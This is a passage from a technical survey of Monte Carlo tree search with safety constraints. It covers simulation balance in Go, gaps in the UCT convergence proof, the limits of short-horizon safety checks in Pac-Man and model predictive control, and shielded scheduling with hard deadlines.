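Experiments with Go programs show that sensible-looking simulations can be poor guides. Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, worked with MoGo, then the strongest 9 by 9 Go program. MoGo played out its simulated games with a handcrafted policy, or set of rules for choosing moves. Gelly and Silver trained other policies through self-play. With little or no randomness added, these beat MoGo's policy by a margin of over 90% in direct play.

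The result was very different inside the search. Gelly and Silver ran UCT with 5,000 simulations per move against the program GnuGo, using the learned policy with the amount of randomness that gave the most accurate values.

| Policy used in the simulations | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 8.9% |
| Learned from self-play | 9.4% |
| Handcrafted | 48.6% |

The learned policy was barely better than random moves. Gelly and Silver also compared average simulation results with hand-labelled values for 200 positions. In their experiments with MoGo, accuracy on this test was closely related to playing strength. They suggest that each policy produces its own distribution of games, and that the averages become less accurate if that distribution leans towards unlikely outcomes.

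Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, made this explanation precise by distinguishing strength from balance. A strong policy makes small errors, while a balanced policy may make large ones that cancel out on average. In one pair of simulated players in their artificial two-player game, one player loses an average of 0.1 points per move and the other loses 0.2. If each makes 50 moves, an even position looks like a 5-point advantage. Another pair play much worse, each losing 0.5 points per move, but their errors cancel and the estimate stays close to zero.

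They then trained policies for Go on a 6 by 6 board. Extending the training for strength from 20,000 to 100,000 games raised a policy's own Elo rating (higher is stronger) from 531 to 850, but lowered the rating of a search that used the policy from 1,104 to 1,023. A policy trained for balance was rated only 658 by itself, but the search that used it reached 1,301.

These results don't apply directly to Pac-Man. In Go, the errors of two opponents can cancel out. A safety filter removes only bad outcomes, so the errors it introduces all bias the values in the same direction, although they may offset the blunders of a random player. Silver and Tesauro also used a simple search that doesn't build a tree, so later visits could not correct the first values. The results show that an expert should judge a simulation rule by the accuracy of the values it produces, not by how sensible the simulated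 play looks.

The weight given to a node's starting value also matters. Gelly and Silver also used prior knowledge to give each new node an estimated value and a chosen number of imaginary visits, which set the estimate's weight. Real visits gradually outweigh the estimate, so it doesn't affect what the search converges to. In a stronger version of MoGo, learned starting values raised the win rate against a higher level of GnuGo from 60% to 69%.

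Busatto-Gaston and colleagues averaged 100 continuations for each first value but counted the result as a single visit, which lets the search correct a biased estimate quickly. In the example above, five more visits averaging −92 lower the risky move's average from 10 to −75. If the first value had counted as 100 visits, the average would still be 5.1, above the safe move's 2.

### The gap in the original UCT proof

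The claim that ordinary search converges at the rate (ln n)/n comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis of UCT. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) argued in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that this analysis is incomplete, citing Szepesvári himself on this point.

The original proof moves up the tree one level at a time. At each level, it requires an exponentially small probability that a node's average is far from its expected value. This holds for independent samples, such as the rewards in the lowest layer. Higher up, the rewards depend on choices the search made further down, which in turn depend on earlier rewards. Shah and colleagues found that a lemma in the proof requires a form of independence that these rewards lack.

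They also doubt that the exponential bound can be proved. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had already shown that it fails even for a single row of slot machines with fixed payouts, where the probability of a large loss shrinks only polynomially with the number of plays.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the best action at a node does badly in each of its first s samples, which happens with probability q^s for some q below 1. The search then neglects this action until its bonus, C · √(ln t / s), makes up for its low average. If the shortfall is g, this takes until about visit

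t = e^(s·g²/C²).

Solving for s and substituting it into q^s gives the probability of such a long delay:

q^s = t^(−c), where c = (C²/g²) · ln(1/q).

So the chance of wasting about t visits falls as a power of t. This is because the logarithmic bonus grows so slowly that a short run of unlucky results can stop the search from choosing a good action for a very long time.

This objection applies to the theorem on rules, because Busatto-Gaston and colleagues restate the disputed bound in an appendix and use it each time their proof moves up a level. Chakraborty repeats the theorem in his thesis with the same bonus and bound. However, the problem lies entirely in the analysis of ordinary search. It does not affect the arguments that restricted search is ordinary search on a pruned tree and that pruning preserves the best value, because neither argument uses the bound.

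Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, describes the original rate as erroneous. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write that logarithmic bonuses are "not sufficient to prove convergence". That is too pessimistic if the question is only whether the search gets there eventually, because a simpler argument avoids the disputed bound:

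- The bonus of a neglected action grows without limit, so every action at every node of the tree receives infinitely many visits.
- In the lowest layer, the average of each action therefore converges to its true value.
- An inferior action cannot keep a fixed share of the visits. Its bonus would shrink towards zero, and its score would fall below that of the best action.
- The node's own average therefore converges to the value of its best action. Since the random outcomes also occur in their true proportions in the long run, the same reasoning applies one level up, and so on to the root.

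With the logarithmic bonus, the bias and the probability of a wrong choice therefore still go to zero, but the rate of convergence is no longer proven.

### What later proofs repair

Shah and colleagues recover a rate by changing the bonus. If the probability of a deviation of size z falls only like 1/z^ξ, the bonus has to grow like a power of the number of visits to keep errors rare. With their recommended settings, and leaving out a constant factor, the bonus for an action with s of a node's t visits is

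t^(1/4) / √s.

For an action with 10 of 100 visits, this bonus is 1.00, compared with 0.68 for the logarithmic bonus with C = 1. For an action with 1,000 of 10,000 visits, the figures are 0.32 and 0.10. The search therefore explores more, and for longer. The bias at the root is then of order 1/√n. If the constants were 1, reducing the bias to 0.01 would take 10,000 iterations, compared with about 650 at the original rate.

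However, this result assumes that every action leads to one known state, as in chess or Go. Shah and colleagues left random outcomes to future work. Dam and colleagues note that a later journal version covers random outcomes using a high-level reduction argument but does not present the algorithm explicitly.

Two other papers treat random outcomes directly, as Pac-Man requires. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) divides each step into the choice of an action and the random outcome that follows. It shows that each outcome occurs about as often as expected, then carries the polynomial bounds through both parts. Dam and colleagues prove the 1/√n rate for MDPs with random outcomes. Their method allows several ways of averaging, including the ordinary average that UCT uses.

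The pruned tree is an MDP with fixed probabilities, so these results should apply to it. A repaired theorem would keep both conditions on the selection rule, replace the logarithmic bonus with a polynomial one, and bound the bias by a constant times 1/√n. However, the proof by Dam and colleagues covers only a search in which every iteration runs to depth H and new nodes get no simulated first value. Adding one bounded value per node is unlikely to change the rate.

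These proofs also assume that one action is strictly better than the rest. This is often false in Pac-Man, for example when two routes to a pellet are equally long and equally safe. Cömer and colleagues point out that anyone who can estimate the gap between the best and second-best actions can calculate suitable constants for the bonus, but in a game too large to solve, this gap is usually unknown.

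*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) still bases the convergence proof for its own tree search on the 2006 proof. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) instead builds on the polynomial bonus and on the proofs of Shah, Cömer and their colleagues.

A fast rate can also be useless in practice. Chang shows that a program can achieve the original (ln n)/n rate by treating each complete strategy as a separate slot machine. But with 4 actions, 10 states and 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) strategies, and the program has to try each one once before the bound applies.

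## What does a rule that looks only a few steps ahead guarantee?

If an action passes the quantifier test over h steps, at least one strategy that begins with that action avoids every bad state for the next h steps, whatever happens, provided the model gives every possible outcome a probability above zero. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues write that "safety is only guaranteed for the next h steps".

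The test shows that a safe strategy exists, but the program doesn't have to follow it. It plays the first action, observes the outcome and runs a new test from the new state. The first test doesn't guarantee that at least one action will pass the second.

Let W_k be the set of states from which the agent can be sure of avoiding bad states for k steps. W₀ contains every state that is not bad. The sets can only shrink as k grows, because an agent that can survive four steps can also survive three. An action passes the h-step test exactly when all its possible outcomes lie in W_{h−1}, because the action uses one of the h steps. But for any action to pass the next test, the new state must lie in W_h, which may be smaller. An agent that lands in W_{h−1} but outside W_h has no allowed action, even though it has followed the rule at every step.

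### A crash on the fifth step

Suppose an agent at a fork must move at every step, and nothing is random. The action "long" leads to a loop that is always safe and earns nothing. The action "short" earns 10 points and takes the agent into cell 1 of a one-way passage of four cells. The agent reaches cell 4 on its fourth step and crashes on its fifth, losing 500 points. All four cells are traps, because the agent can't avoid the crash once it enters the passage.

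| Position | Steps to the crash | h = 3 | h = 4 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, taking "short" | 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Removed |
| Cell 1 | 4 | "Forward" allowed | No action left | Never reached |
| Cell 2 | 3 | No action left | No action left | Never reached |

With h = 3, the agent makes two moves that both pass the test and then has no allowed action in cell 2. With h = 4, this happens one move earlier, in cell 1. Detecting the problem one move earlier doesn't help, because the only decision that mattered was at the fork. Only the rule with h = 5 removes "short" while the agent can still choose "long".

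The planning horizon H also affects whether the agent takes "short". If H is 4 or less, the search doesn't reach the crash either, so it chooses "short", which gives 10 points instead of none. With H = 10, as in the Pac-Man experiments, "short" is worth 10 − 500 = −490 points, so a search with enough samples chooses "long" even though the three-step rule allows both.

This second safeguard relies only on average scores, which can favour "short" if the crash is rare enough. The agent therefore depends on the scoring to avoid any danger more than h steps away, even if the expert wrote the rule because the scoring could not be trusted to prevent crashes.

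### A fixed end date and a sliding window

The problem disappears if the task ends at a fixed time T and every check runs to that time. The first check covers T steps, the next T − 1, and so on. A strategy that passes the first check covers the whole task, so whatever happens on the first step, the rest of the strategy covers the remaining steps. The agent moves from W_T to W_{T−1} to W_{T−2}, so it is always in the set that the next check requires and always has an allowed action. If the corridor task ended after four steps, "short" would be the right choice, because the agent would finish in cell 4 with 10 points and no crash.

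A receding-horizon planner instead uses a window that slides forward with each move, adding one step at the far end that no earlier check covered. In the corridor with h = 3, the check at the fork covers cells 1 to 3, and the check in cell 1 covers cells 2 to 4. The check in cell 2 is the first to include the crash.

Pac-Man stops after 300 steps. If a check to step 300 passed at the start, some action would pass at every later step too. But the 2020 program could look only three steps ahead, and with several ghosts that full check might fail at the start anyway.

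Even with a fixed end date, the argument assumes that the constraints don't become stricter along the way. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) studies a case in which they can, where a robot has to finish a mission among moving agents, such as pedestrians, whose paths it can only predict. The method draws a region around each predicted position, large enough to contain the agent with high probability, and the robot plans a path that avoids these regions. New observations change the predictions, so a new region may cover a path that was acceptable a moment earlier, and the robot may then have no acceptable plan left.

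Their solution is to keep the old predictions. They calibrate the regions on recorded paths so that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all the predictions made during the mission hold at once. If two regions for the same moment both contain the pedestrian, he must be where they overlap. The robot therefore has to avoid a place only if every prediction so far rules it out. A new prediction can only free up space, so the rest of an acceptable plan stays acceptable until the mission ends.

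This method assumes that the robot's position doesn't influence how the pedestrians move. In Pac-Man, the same assumption would hold for the random ghosts but not for the directional ghosts, which chase Pac-Man.

### Recursive feasibility

Control engineers have long dealt with the same problem in model predictive control (MPC), their version of receding-horizon planning. An MPC controller plans a sequence of inputs, and the planning problem is feasible if at least one sequence satisfies all the constraints. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines recursive feasibility to mean that a feasible problem is still feasible after the controller applies the next input.

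Even a simple linear system can lose this property. The course page *Recursive feasibility* gives an example in which this happens because the limits on the inputs are too tight. *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) covers how to test for the property.

In the usual proof, which the textbook explains, the new plan is the one that passed the last check, minus the step just carried out and plus one new step at the end. If the model is exact and the added step is safe, this plan is valid for the new window. In the corridor with h = 3, the plan from cell 1 is "forward" three times, which ends in cell 4. Once the agent reaches cell 2, two of these steps remain, and the only step it can add is the one that crashes. The proof therefore needs an extra condition on where each plan ends, and such conditions are one way to make a short check guarantee permanent safety.

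*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties of a state. A state is initially feasible if some strategy satisfies the constraint over the current window. It is endlessly feasible if, in addition, every strategy that satisfies the constraint leads to another initially feasible state, and so on forever. The definition covers every such strategy because the rewards determine which one the controller follows.

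With h = 3, the fork in the corridor is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible. A permanently safe strategy exists, since the agent can take "long". But the rule also allows "short", and the agent may take it for the 10 points. Knowing that a safe strategy exists is therefore not enough to keep the agent safe unless the rule also removes the actions after which none remains.

### Braking too late

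Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem using a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, can brake by at most 10 metres per second squared, and minimises braking. The constraint is that the car must not hit the obstacle within the next n steps.

Suppose n = 5 and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 6.2 metres from the obstacle. Under their equations, it stops after 5.5 metres if it brakes fully from now on.

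| Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Five-step check | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 m | 5.5 m | Passes without braking | Coasts |
| 5.2 m | 5.5 m | Passes without braking | Coasts |
| 4.2 m | 5.5 m | Passes only with hard braking | Brakes |
| 3.2 m | At least 4.5 m | Fails | No allowed action |

The car covers one metre per step when it coasts, so with 6.2 metres left it can coast for five steps without hitting anything. Coasting carries no penalty, so the controller chooses it. One step later a collision is certain, but the check passes twice more before it fails. By then the car has begun to brake, but its speed is still at least 9 metres per second. Even under full braking, it would travel another 3.5 metres in the next five steps, more than the 3.2 metres it has left.

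A short window therefore causes two kinds of error. The check accepts states in which a crash is already inevitable, and it lets the controller enter such states from ones in which it could still have avoided a crash. Yang and colleagues found both errors in simulations with short windows, and the errors shrank as the window grew longer. With n = 10, three sets of states were almost the same: those that passed the check, those from which the controller stayed safe, and those from which at least one controller could stay safe. A car at 10 metres per second needs exactly ten steps to brake to a standstill, so this window covers the whole manoeuvre.

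*Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* (Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann) proves a related result for a class of linear systems. A sufficiently long horizon is enough to keep the system safe from any starting state in a closed and bounded set, provided the set lies strictly inside the region where permanent safety is possible. The result does not cover Pac-Man, because its maze and random ghosts are not a system of this kind.

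### What the program does when no action passes

If the check rejects every action, the 2020 Pac-Man program drops the rule and searches among all actions, because it still has to move. The restriction therefore disappears exactly when the ghosts are so close that no move is certain to be safe for three steps. The simulation rule still applies, but its first values are likely to be too optimistic in these positions.

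Dropping the rule also weakens the guarantee. After Pac-Man plays an action that passed a three-step test, at least one action must still be safe for the remaining two steps. But if no action passes a new three-step test, the program considers every action, including any that risk immediate capture. A passed test therefore guarantees safety only for the next step. If the program instead repeated the test with h = 2, at least one action would pass, and Pac-Man would be safe for all three steps covered by the first test.

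Chakraborty writes in his thesis that the quantifier test may often be too restrictive. The safety score that Chakraborty and colleagues used in 2023 always leaves at least one action allowed, because some action must have the highest score.

The choice of fallback can change the move. Suppose Pac-Man is in a position where no action passes a three-step test. This example ignores the one-point penalty for each step.

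| Move | Risk of capture | Chance of surviving three steps | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat into a side corridor | None for two steps, then 50% | 50% | −250 |
| Run through an empty gap | 5% at once, none later | 95% | −25 |
| Run through a gap with four pellets behind it | 10% at once, none later | 90% | −14 |

Without the rule, a search with accurate averages picks the gap with the pellets, which doubles the immediate risk to gain 40 points. A two-step test allows only the retreat, which fully meets the earlier test's guarantee but gives Pac-Man by far the worst chance of survival. If the program allows only the action with the best safety score, it picks the empty gap.

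*Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (2024) describes a similar fallback for games in which the program sometimes has time for fewer simulations than there are actions. Before the search begins, the program tries each action several times, counts the immediate losses, and keeps only the actions with the fewest. This always leaves at least one action, but it checks only one step ahead and can miss a risky action by chance. An action with a 10% chance of losing immediately has about a 35% chance of showing no loss in ten tries.

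In some control problems, no plan is certain to satisfy the constraints because random disturbances can be arbitrarily large. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) loosens the constraints so that the controller still has a feasible plan from the state it has measured. Like the safety score, this method weakens the restriction, whereas the 2020 program removes it.

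### What the 70% result can show

Chakraborty and colleagues ran an experiment without search in which Pac-Man always took one of the moves with the highest eight-step score. He survived 300 steps in 70% of games. The thesis reports a matching experiment of 100 games in which Pac-Man chose at random among the safest moves. He lost 30, won 5 and reached the 300-step limit in the other 65. When he chose at random among all moves, he lost every game. The rule is therefore very effective, but it falls well short of guaranteeing permanent safety.

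Each of the 30 losses must have come from a position where no move was certain to keep Pac-Man safe for eight steps. If there had been a safe move, it would have scored 1, and Pac-Man would have chosen it or another move that scored 1. No ghost could then have caught him on the next step. An eight-step quantifier test would therefore have allowed no action at some point in at least 30 of the 100 games.

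The result doesn't show how many of these positions Pac-Man could have avoided. Several ghosts together can leave him without any safe strategy, so some losses may be unavoidable however far ahead the player looks.

Other losses may come from the eight-step limit, because the move that is safest for a few steps is not always the safest in the long run. Suppose the agent in cell 2 of the corridor could also try to jump back to the safe loop, which would succeed 80% of the time and otherwise end in a crash. Over two steps, "forward" scores 1 and the jump scores 0.8, so the rule picks "forward". Over three steps, "forward" scores 0, so the rule picks the jump.

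Many of the losses seem to have been avoidable, since the full search lost only 9 of 100 games in the same table of the thesis. That search used the eight-step score at the root, together with the simulation rule. Both players chose from the moves with the highest safety score, so any real difference in safety must come from how they chose among them. The search had an advantage in that choice because its terminal rewards favour positions far from the ghosts, which may help beyond the eighth step.

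However, the search also won 90 games, and a win shortens the time in danger by ending the game early. The average game length can be calculated from the scores in the thesis, because each step subtracts one point and the points for pellets, wins and losses are known.

| Player | Losses in 100 games | Average length | Steps per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the safest moves | 30 | 247 steps | About 820 |
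| Search with both rules | 9 | 137 steps | About 1,520 |

If the search had faced the same risk of losing per step as the random player, it would have lost about 17 games instead of 30, because its games were shorter. Shorter games can therefore explain more than half of the drop from 30 losses to 9. The remaining drop from 17 to 9 suggests that the search also played more safely, but with so few losses it could be due to chance. The table also shows that a small risk per step adds up, since one loss in about 820 steps is enough to end 30% of the games.

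A model checker such as Storm could show how many losses were unavoidable by computing the highest probability of surviving 300 steps under any strategy. It can handle the small grid if the pellets are left out. A result close to 70% would mean that the eight-step rule is already nearly as safe as possible, while 95% would mean that most of the losses come from looking only eight steps ahead.

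## How far must a rule look, and what can replace a longer lookahead?

Checking a rule over more steps exposes more traps, and in a finite model a long enough horizon exposes them all. A simple count gives an upper limit on the horizon needed. In Pac-Man that limit is millions of steps, so lasting safety has to come from something other than a longer check.

### A horizon that is always long enough

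As before, W_k is the set of states from which the agent can be sure of avoiding bad states for k steps, and n is the number of states that are not bad. W₀ contains all n of them. A program can compute the later sets in rounds:

W_{k+1} = the states in W_k with at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in W_k.

If a round removes nothing, the next round starts from the same set and removes nothing either. Every earlier round removes at least one state, and there are only n states, so the sets stop shrinking after at most n rounds.

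The states that remain are permanently safe, because each has an action that always leads to another of them. If any exist, the shrinking ends after at most n − 1 rounds, and W_{n−1} contains only permanently safe states. An action passes the h-step test exactly when all its outcomes lie in W_{h−1}, so with h = n every action that passes leads to a permanently safe state. If no state is permanently safe, W_n is empty and no action passes the n-step test in any state.

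In some models, the test must cover all n steps. Suppose the agent can wait on a safe square or enter a one-way passage of n − 1 cells that ends in a crash. The crash comes on step n, so a test over n − 1 steps still allows the agent to enter.

The small Pac-Man grid has about 10⁷ states even without the pellets, so the bound on the horizon is about ten million steps. The quantifier test reached a horizon of 3 steps, and the safety score reached 8. Games end after 300 steps, so no longer horizon is needed, but even 300 steps is far beyond what either method can handle.

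The sets may stop shrinking much sooner than the bound suggests, but checking this requires running the rounds on the whole model, which is the same computation that builds a classical shield. So if the model fits in memory, a shield is a better choice than a long check at every move.

A longer horizon also makes the rule stricter, because the sets can only shrink. In a maze where several ghosts can trap Pac-Man whatever he does, an n-step test could reject every move in most positions. It could even reject moves that lead to a capture only if all the ghosts make a long series of unlikely turns.

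### The cost of a longer check

Over h steps, the quantifier test switches between "for all" and "there is" 2h − 2 times, which is 4 times for three steps and 18 for ten. With no limit on the number of switches, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

The safety score has no such switches, but its model grows with h because it contains every state within h steps of the current one. In a corridor, the number of squares within reach grows roughly in proportion to h, so doubling h multiplies the number of combined positions of Pac-Man and four ghosts by up to 2⁵ = 32. At that rate, computing the score would take more than four minutes for sixteen steps, compared with 8 seconds for eight. The growth stops once the whole grid is within reach.

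### The cost of a longer search

A longer planning horizon H also lets the agent detect distant dangers through the rewards. At an open crossing, each extra step can make the full tree 324 times larger, but a search of 100 iterations still adds at most 100 nodes. The extra steps therefore mostly lengthen the random continuations that give new nodes their first values.

Suppose a random player has a 5% chance of being caught at each step. It survives ten steps 60% of the time and thirty steps 21% of the time, so a longer horizon makes the first values depend more on the random player's mistakes. A simulation rule with rejection sampling removes these captures, but it needs an average of 1.7 attempts per accepted path over ten steps, 4.7 over thirty and about 170 over a hundred.

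UCT can also take far longer to find the best path in a deep tree. Coquelin and Munos (2014), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a deterministic tree that shows this. At each of D successive choices, the agent can stay on the main path or leave it. Leaving at the first choice earns (D − 1)/D, leaving at the second earns (D − 2)/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. Staying to the end earns 1. With D = 20, the rewards for leaving are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on, so staying looks worse than leaving at every choice until the search first reaches the end.

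Let n_d be the number of visits to the point after d choices on the main path, counted when the search first earns the 1. Until then, staying looks worse than leaving by at least 1/D. The search therefore stays only when the bonus for staying is at least 1/D, and this bonus grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the visits. With a bonus of √(2 ln N / n), this gives

n_{d−1} ≥ e^(n_d / 2D²).

Coquelin and Munos conclude that the delay can grow like D − 1 nested exponentials. The inequality has little effect while n_d is small, but the search takes the better-looking exit at least as often as the main path, so n_{d−1} is at least 2n_d. For D = 20, this doubling raises the count from 2 near the end of the path to 8,192 at seven choices from the root. Nearer the root, the exponential inequality gives the larger bound. The count is at least 28,000 at six choices from the root, about 10¹⁵ at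 five, and a number with about 800 billion digits at four, with four more exponentials before the root.

For D = 10, the same two inequalities prove a delay of only 1,024 iterations, the number of complete paths in the tree. That is still ten times the budget of the 2020 Pac-Man program. The convergence theorem holds in both cases, but these delays show how large its unstated constant can be.

Coquelin and Munos also propose a larger bonus that limits the worst-case loss to a multiple of (1 + √2)^D. But the search then samples all actions almost equally for a long time, even when one branch is plainly better.

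### When more search gives worse decisions

Before it converges, UCT can get worse as it searches more. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) demonstrated this in artificial two-player games in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses the win with a probability called the critical rate.

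They generated 500 games for each setting, most of them 50 moves deep, and ran UCT with between 10 and 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more iterations led to worse first moves, regardless of the number of moves per position, the exploration constant or the method of evaluation. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

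Averaging causes this. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, all the positions one level below the right move are wins, but only half of those below the wrong move are. This gap of 50 percentage points halves with each further level and is about 0.1 points after ten levels. A search that spreads its visits widely through a deep tree averages mostly over deep positions, so the two moves get nearly the same average value even if the search evaluates every position perfectly. The formal proof requires an extreme exploration constant, about 330 for a tree of 100 nodes, but the effect appeared in the experiments at much lower values.

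Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, but they did not test whether UCT gets worse with more search in chess. They varied the number of iterations, not the horizon, and their games have an opponent instead of chance, so the size of the effect in an MDP is unknown. They recommend plotting decision quality against the search budget before relying on a larger budget. A selection rule may reduce the problem because it keeps the losing moves it detects out of the averages.

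### Rules for which one step is enough

A one-step check is enough to keep Pac-Man safe from a single ghost in a maze without dead ends. This rule is inductive, meaning the first round of the computation above removes nothing.

Pac-Man always has at least two exits in such a maze. The ghost can threaten both only if it is next to both, which on a grid requires an open two-by-two block with Pac-Man and the ghost at opposite corners. A maze of narrow corridors has no such block, so at least one exit is always safe. A second ghost can cover the other exit, so with two ghosts the rule is no longer inductive.

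An expert can sometimes replace a longer lookahead by strengthening a rule until it is inductive. In the earlier braking example, the rule "no collision" needed a check of about ten steps. The stronger rule "the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance" uses the expert's formula for stopping distance and needs a check of only one step. At 10 metres per second and 6.2 metres from the obstacle, the car needs 5.5 metres to stop. Coasting for one step would leave 5.2 metres at the same speed, so the one-step check rejects it, whereas the five-step collision check allowed it. Braking also leaves 5.2 metres, but at 9 metres per second the car needs only 4.5 metres to stop. Full braking always preserves the stronger rule, so the controller never runs out of allowed actions.

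### Scheduling with hard deadlines

*Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) applied an inductive rule to a processor that several tasks share. The processor works on one task per tick and can interrupt it at any time. Each task sends jobs at random intervals, and each job has a random running time and a deadline. Every job from a hard task must meet its deadline. A late job from a soft task adds a fixed penalty, and the aim is to minimise the average penalty per tick.

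In one of their examples, a hard job and a soft job arrive together every three ticks and are due after two. The hard job needs one tick. The soft job needs one tick with probability 0.4 and two with probability 0.6, and being late incurs a cost of 10. Since the hard job must take one of the two ticks, the soft job is late 60% of the time, and the lowest possible cost is 0.6 × 10 / 3 = 2 per tick. A scheduler that never runs the soft job is equally safe but has a cost of 3.33 per tick.

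The deadline-first rule always runs the waiting hard job with the earliest deadline and allows soft jobs only when no hard job is waiting. It never misses a hard deadline if some scheduler can meet them all. Suppose a schedule meets every hard deadline but at some tick runs job B while job A is waiting with an earlier deadline. That tick can be swapped with the next one that A receives. A then runs sooner, and B gets its tick back before A's deadline and therefore before its own. Repeating such swaps turns the schedule into a deadline-first schedule without making any hard job late.

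The most permissive rule allows every action after which the scheduler can still guarantee all hard deadlines, so it always allows the best safe schedule. A program called AbsSynthe computed this rule in advance. Deadline-first is also safe, but it can exclude the best safe schedule and so violate the optimality condition. Suppose a soft job and a hard job each need one tick, and the soft job is due after one tick and the hard job after two. Running the soft job first meets both deadlines, but deadline-first runs the hard job first and makes the soft one late.

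Both rules depend only on which running times and intervals are possible, not on how likely they are. Soft jobs don't affect whether the hard deadlines can be met, so the permissive rule can ignore them, much as the Pac-Man safety model leaves out the pellets.

Chakraborty reports the full results in his thesis. The search used a planning horizon of 30, with 500 nodes per decision and 100 random simulations per node, and each decision took one to four minutes. The terminal rewards estimated which soft jobs would be late if all the hard jobs and the more expensive soft jobs went first. Without a rule, the search relied on a very high penalty for missing a hard deadline. The table gives the average cost over 600 ticks for the systems with hard tasks.

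| Tasks | States | Lowest possible cost | MCTS, no rule | MCTS, most permissive rule | MCTS, deadline-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple test system | 10² | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hard, 2 soft | 10⁴ | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1 hard, 3 soft | 10⁵ | 0.28 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 2 hard, 1 soft | 10⁴ | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 hard, 5 soft | 10¹⁰ | Not computed | 3.44 | 1.93 | 2.14 |
| 3 hard, 6 soft | 10¹⁴ | Not computed | 4.17 | 2.88 | 2.97 |
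| 2 hard, 10 soft | 10²² | Not computed | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 hard, 12 soft | 10³⁰ | Not computed | 2.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

Both rules lowered the cost in every system. The unrestricted search missed no hard deadlines in these runs, so its extra cost comes entirely from late soft jobs. This is probably because its random simulations often miss hard deadlines, and the huge penalties hide the much smaller differences in soft costs. The lack of missed deadlines in the runs is weak evidence of safety, because 600 ticks are too few to reveal rare misses.

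Deadline-first performed almost as well as the most permissive rule. With three hard and six soft tasks, its cost was 2.97 against 2.88, a difference that could be chance. The clearest loss was with two hard tasks and one soft task, where the permissive search reached the optimum of 0 and deadline-first had a cost of 0.20. With one hard and three soft tasks, most of deadline-first's gap from the optimum came from the search itself, since even the permissive version had a cost of 0.45 when 0.28 was possible.

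Chakraborty also tested deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the long-term value of each action. It was the only method that missed hard deadlines, which it did in six of the eight systems when used with a high penalty and no shield. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues found that training longer and raising the penalty further did not solve this problem.

With either rule as a shield, deep Q-learning missed none, and in the smallest systems its costs were close to those of the search. In the largest system, however, its cost was 2.68 with the permissive shield and 2.87 with deadline-first, more than twice that of the search with the same rules.

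### Plans that end somewhere safe

Sometimes an expert has no inductive rule for the whole problem but knows a small region in which the agent can stay safe forever, such as the states in which a car is parked. The program can then require each plan to avoid bad states and end in this region.

Let B₀ be the known region, and let B_{k+1} contain every state that is not bad and has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in B_k. These sets grow with k because the agent can always stay in the region, whereas the sets W_k shrink. An action passes if all its possible outcomes lie in B_{h−1}. From each of these outcomes, some action leads into B_{h−2} or, if the agent is already in the region, keeps it there. Both sets are contained in B_{h−1}, so at least one action passes the next test. An agent that starts in B_h and takes only passing actions therefore stays safe forever, even if h is small.

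A small h makes the rule overly cautious. Suppose the known region is all states where the car is stationary in front of the obstacle, and braking slows the car by 1 metre per second per step. With h = 5, the car must be able to stop within four steps of its next action, so it can cruise at no more than 4 metres per second, even if the obstacle is a kilometre away.

A backup policy, which is a fixed way of getting back to safety such as "brake fully", can remove this speed limit. To check an action, the program simulates only this policy until the agent reaches the safe region, instead of searching through every possible reply, so it can look many steps ahead. If the simulation succeeds, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy from its current position, which the previous check has shown to work.

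This approach is called model predictive shielding. Pflueger and Everett (2025) trace its development in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*. The first version, used to balance a pole on a moving cart, checked at each step that a plan existed for returning to states a simple controller could stabilise. A robust version handles random outcomes by sampling, and a dynamic version picks the backup plan with the highest reward.

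Sampling gives a weaker guarantee than an exact check. If a backup policy succeeds in all of 300 independent simulations, its risk of failure could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

All these versions need a description of the safe states. The method of Pflueger and Everett needs only a simulator, but it assumes that the agent can never leave an unsafe state, such as a robot being broken. If the agent can get back to its previous, safe state after an action, the action cannot have led to an unsafe one. The program therefore simulates each proposed action and searches for a way back. If it finds one, the agent takes the action. If not, the program tries another proposal, and after a set number of failures it abandons the run.

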